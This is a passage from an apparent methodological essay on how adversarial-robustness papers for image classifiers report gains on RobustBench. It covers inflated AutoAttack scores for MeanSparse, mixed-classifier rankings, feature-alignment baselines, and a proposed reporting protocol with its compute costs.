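MeanSparse reported a record 72.08% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, up from 71.07% for its starting point, a network by Peng and colleagues. On ImageNet the gain was much smaller, from 59.56% to 59.64%, or four images in a test set of 5,000.

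These gains did not survive a stronger attack. Where the operator replaces a feature with its mean, its output is flat and the gradient is zero, so an attack that follows gradients gets no direction from that feature. An attacker can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real network forward but substitutes a smooth function for the operator when computing gradients. RobustBench attributes the lower MeanSparse scores to AutoAttack's two versions of PGD combined with BPDA:

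| Base network | Base, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | Base, best known | MeanSparse, best known | Change, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.71% | 73.10% | −0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues | 71.07% | 72.08% | 71.07% | 68.94% | −2.13 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.66% | 42.25% | −0.41 |

AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of the three modified networks by 2.2 to 3.1 points, more than the reported gain in every row. None of the three has a reliability warning on the leaderboard. Croce and colleagues invite outside evaluations especially where AutoAttack signals a problem, but here someone had to find the problem without that signal. Similarly, the neural ODE network beat its base by 4.7 points under AutoAttack but ended up 2.4 points below it.

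These figures don't establish that MeanSparse makes networks less robust. They are all upper bounds, and the lower ones come from an attack designed around the operator. The base networks have no such operator, so BPDA would change nothing for them, but a different attack developed with as much effort might lower their scores too. One additional attack, MALT, lowered the CIFAR-100 base's score by only 0.01 points. The two CIFAR-10 bases have only AutoAttack results.

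One check that needs little compute would be to test each base on the attacked images that fooled its MeanSparse version. A deficit of 0.41 points might disappear under this test, but one of 2.13 points probably would not.

Either way, no evidence of a gain remains. The network that ranks second on CIFAR-10, by Bartoldson and colleagues, was trained with 300 million generated images and a record amount of training compute.

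### Models that combine a robust and an accurate network

For some methods, a ranking by robust accuracy is unfair in the other direction. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, and Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, wanted to raise clean accuracy while giving up as little robustness as possible. Both methods average the class probabilities of an ordinary, accurate network $g$ and a robust network $h$:

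$$p(x) = (1-\alpha)\,g(x) + \alpha\,h(x)$$

If an attack makes $g$ assign probability 1 to a wrong class, the average still favors the correct class as long as $h$ favors it by a margin of more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is 0.25 when $\alpha=0.8$. On a clean image, with the same $\alpha$, the average is right if $h$ favors a wrong class by less than 0.25 and $g$ assigns probability 1 to the correct one. The combination therefore works well if robust networks are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Bai and colleagues found this in many robust networks, even when they compared correct answers under attack with mistakes on clean images.

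MixedNUTS exaggerates this difference in confidence by transforming the robust network's output scores with a function with three adjustable parameters. Bai and colleagues set these parameters without any training. They attack 1,000 images, which takes about an hour on one GPU for CIFAR-100, and then search 512 parameter combinations in under ten seconds on a laptop. Adaptive smoothing instead trains a third network, adapted from a detector of attacked images, to choose $\alpha$ separately for each image.

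The table compares both methods with the WRN-70-16 of Wang, Pang and colleagues, using the clean and best known robust accuracies on RobustBench.

| Benchmark and model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean change | Robust change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 alone | 75.22% | 42.66% | – | – |
| CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% | +7.86 | −0.86 |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% | +9.99 | −3.94 |
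| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 alone | 93.25% | 70.69% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% | +1.94 | −0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% | +1.98 | −2.63 |

For MixedNUTS on CIFAR-100, these differences almost exactly match the paper's. In the other rows, the base model is inferred from the leaderboard's notes, which describe a WRN-70-16 trained with 50 million generated images. The CIFAR-10 version of MixedNUTS may have used the similar network of Peng and colleagues instead, which would make its loss in robust accuracy 1.36 points.

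On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS classifies 786 more clean images correctly and resists the attack on about 86 fewer. If a share $q$ of all inputs is under attack, it makes fewer mistakes than its base as long as

$$7.86\,(1-q) > 0.86\,q$$

which holds until about 90% of inputs are attacks. For adaptive smoothing the break-even point is about 72%. Most applications would face far fewer attacks than that, yet the leaderboard puts both models below their base.

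MixedNUTS also ranks above methods that did more for robustness. It is third on CIFAR-100, one place ahead of the decoupled KL loss, which slightly improved on a matched baseline. The decoupled KL entry is a WRN-28-10, while MixedNUTS got its robustness from a much larger network, since the accurate network it combines with that one has almost none.

However, the accurate network can be trained on outside data. Bai and colleagues list this as an advantage of both methods, since ordinary networks benefit greatly from pre-training on large datasets. Their ImageNet version of MixedNUTS uses ImageNet-21k, which is larger than the usual ImageNet training set, so some of the gain in clean accuracy comes from the extra data. To isolate the effect of mixing, a paper would have to compare it with another way of using the same pre-trained network, such as adversarially training it.

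### Feature alignment and its baselines

Huang and colleagues, who align a classifier's features with those of a diffusion model, chose a much closer baseline. On CIFAR they kept the 2023 recipe of Wang, Pang and colleagues, including its released image sets, and added one loss term. The same diffusion model generated the images and supplies the features, so the new method has no additional source of data.

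Huang and colleagues' best network, a ViT-B/2 trained with 50 million generated images for 2,000 epochs, reached 72.03% on CIFAR-10, which would be third on RobustBench. They compared it with another ViT-B/2, trained by a different group in 2025 with the same images, which had reached 71.31%. The gain was therefore 0.72 points. The best-known earlier result with the same images and number of epochs is 70.69%, from the WRN-70-16. Using that as the baseline would have given a gain of 1.34 points, but nearly half of it would have come from the change of network.

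The gain from alignment is about as large on CIFAR-100 with a million generated images:

| Benchmark and network | Generated images | Robust gain | Clean gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 20 million | +0.55 | +0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | +0.72 | +0.78 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | +0.55 | +1.51 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/2 | 1 million | +0.91 | +1.42 |

These comparisons still favor the new method a little. Huang and colleagues ran their method three times but did not retrain the baselines. They also tuned the weight of the new loss term on CIFAR-100 without retuning the old recipe. The gains are probably real, though. On the WRN-28-10 with 20 million images, the three runs varied by only ±0.03, and the 0.55-point gain is more than four times the run-to-run spread that Wang, Pang and colleagues measured for their recipe with a million images.

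Huang and colleagues also tried features learned from outside images by replacing the CIFAR-10 diffusion model with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image generator trained on web images. With a million generated CIFAR-10 images, this raised robust accuracy from 63.35% to 63.60%, while the CIFAR-10 diffusion model raised it to 64.09%. The gain therefore did not require outside data, which were less useful in this form.

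On ImageNet, outside data had a much bigger effect. The networks there normally start from DINOv3's web-trained weights, but Huang and colleagues also trained a ViT-B/16 from scratch:

| Starting weights | Without alignment | With alignment | Method gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.06% | 50.24% | +2.18 |
| DINOv3 | 54.88% | 55.53% | +0.65 |

Starting from DINOv3 adds 6.82 points without alignment and 5.29 with it, assuming the training was otherwise comparable. A paper that compared an aligned network starting from DINOv3 with an unaligned one trained from scratch would report a gain of 7.47 points. Alignment would account for less than a third of that gain, whether its effect was measured on networks trained from scratch or on networks starting from DINOv3.

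### Comparisons without generated images

Papers can also leave generated images out of the comparison. Wang, Liu and colleagues do this in the main experiments for DUCAT, the method with dummy classes, and report better results than 18 earlier methods. They estimate that the best robust accuracy without added data has risen by only about one point a year since 2018, so a one-point gain is a good result in this group.

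This is a fair comparison for anyone who has only the 50,000 real images. It doesn't show whether the gain would remain with generated images, and the paper's single run with a million generated images has no matching run of the old method. DUCAT also shares MeanSparse's other problem, since an attack designed to target its dummy classes halved its measured robustness.

### A reporting protocol

Pan and colleagues have called for revised evaluation protocols. These cases suggest what a paper on a new training method should report:

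1. Results for the old and new methods, each with and without the same public set of generated images.
2. The network, the computation and the number of settings tried, which should be equal for the two methods. The computation should include any helper networks.
3. Several runs of every combination, including the baseline, with different random seeds.
4. Clean accuracy, and robust accuracy under the same attacks for both methods. If the new method has an unusual component, this should include an attack fitted to it, with the resulting images also tried on the baseline.
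5. A list of the test images that each network resists, and a paired test of the difference.
6. Every dataset that any network involved has learned from. This covers the generator, the labeling classifier, the starting weights and any network that supplies features or predictions.

Researchers testing an add-on such as MeanSparse could meet the first requirement without training a network themselves. They would only have to apply the add-on to one published network trained with generated images and one trained without them.

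A fair comparison needs equal effort in the attacks as well as the training. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that mismatched models, unverified implementations and uneven computing budgets bias robustness tests.

Research on attacks already uses paired tests. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares two versions of an attack by counting the images that only one of them breaks and applying an exact McNemar test. The same test works for two networks under one attack. If the networks are equally robust, each image on which they disagree is like a coin toss. Suppose they disagree on 20 images, and the new network withstands the attack on 15 of them. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, so the difference would be just significant at the usual 5% level.

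The number of seeds should depend on how much the results vary. Rebuffi and colleagues measured a spread of ±0.39 points without generated images, and Wang, Pang and colleagues measured ±0.12 with a million of them. The standard error should be at most about 0.2 to detect a method gain of 0.4 points. With a spread of $s$ and $k$ runs of each method, the standard error is $s\sqrt{2/k}$, so the comparison without generated images needs eight runs per method. Measuring the interaction equally precisely takes about nine runs per method without generated images and five with them. The noisier runs also need less compute, because training on the real images alone stops improving results much sooner.

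### What the protocol would cost

Huang and colleagues needed about two minutes per CIFAR epoch on four H100 GPUs, or 27 GPU-hours for 200 epochs and 53 for 400. Suppose a group trains for 200 epochs without generated images and 400 with a million of them:

| Experiment | GPU-hours | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Four combinations, three seeds each | 480 | 20 days |
| Enough seeds to measure the interaction (nine and five) | about 1,010 | 42 days |
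| Three seeds, but 20 million images and 2,400 epochs | about 2,080 | 87 days |

Tuning each of the four combinations by trying five settings would take another 800 GPU-hours with the shorter schedule, more than the twelve final runs. Huang and colleagues used about 6,000 GPU-hours in total and still skipped most of the tuning to save computation. A university group with one or two GPUs could not do all of this for every idea.

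Smaller networks would make baselines faster to train. DUCAT's developers trained a ResNet-18 in about four hours on a consumer GPU, so twelve runs of that length would take two days. But results from small networks may not hold for larger ones. For example, CutMix hurt a WRN-28-10 trained with outside images but helped a WRN-70-16.

Sharing the baseline runs would save more. If the maintainers of a leaderboard trained the old method once, with several seeds, each group would need to train only the new method, which is half of the runs. The maintainers could also publish which test images each network classified correctly under attack, since 10,000 yes-or-no results take up only 1.25 kilobytes. Each group would still need to reproduce at least one baseline run with its own code. Otherwise, a failed reproduction like the one by Debenedetti and colleagues could be mistaken for a method gain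 or hide one.

### Separate rankings and a fixed data pool

RobustBench could rank entries with no added images, generated images and outside images in separate tables, which would take researchers almost no effort. On CIFAR-10, the first table would start with seven entries between 57.14% and 58.09%, making small method gains much easier to see. However, the order would still depend partly on network size. Someone would also have to decide where to put a network that starts from pre-trained weights, or one like MixedNUTS that may use generated images in one half and outside images in the other.

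A fixed data pool would be stricter. Everyone in that ranking would train on the same image files, such as the million images that Wang, Pang and colleagues released, with the same compute limit. No group could then gain an advantage from a better generator, and small groups would not have to train one. Generated images would suit this pool better than images from 80M-TI, which has been withdrawn.

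The main drawback is that a fixed pool goes out of date. Researchers would gradually adapt their methods to its images, and a loss that works best with a million images from a 2022 generator may not work best with 50 million from a newer one. The organizers could replace the pool every few years and rerun a few old methods on the new one, which would also show which earlier gains carry over. Work on better generators would need its own ranking, in which the training method is fixed and the images vary.

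For add-ons, one extra column would largely separate the method's gain from the gain already in its base model. RobustBench's notes already list the base model of every MeanSparse entry, so the table could also show the change in robust accuracy from that base, with each model tested under the strongest attacks known for it. The entry now in second place on CIFAR-10 would show −0.61 in that column.
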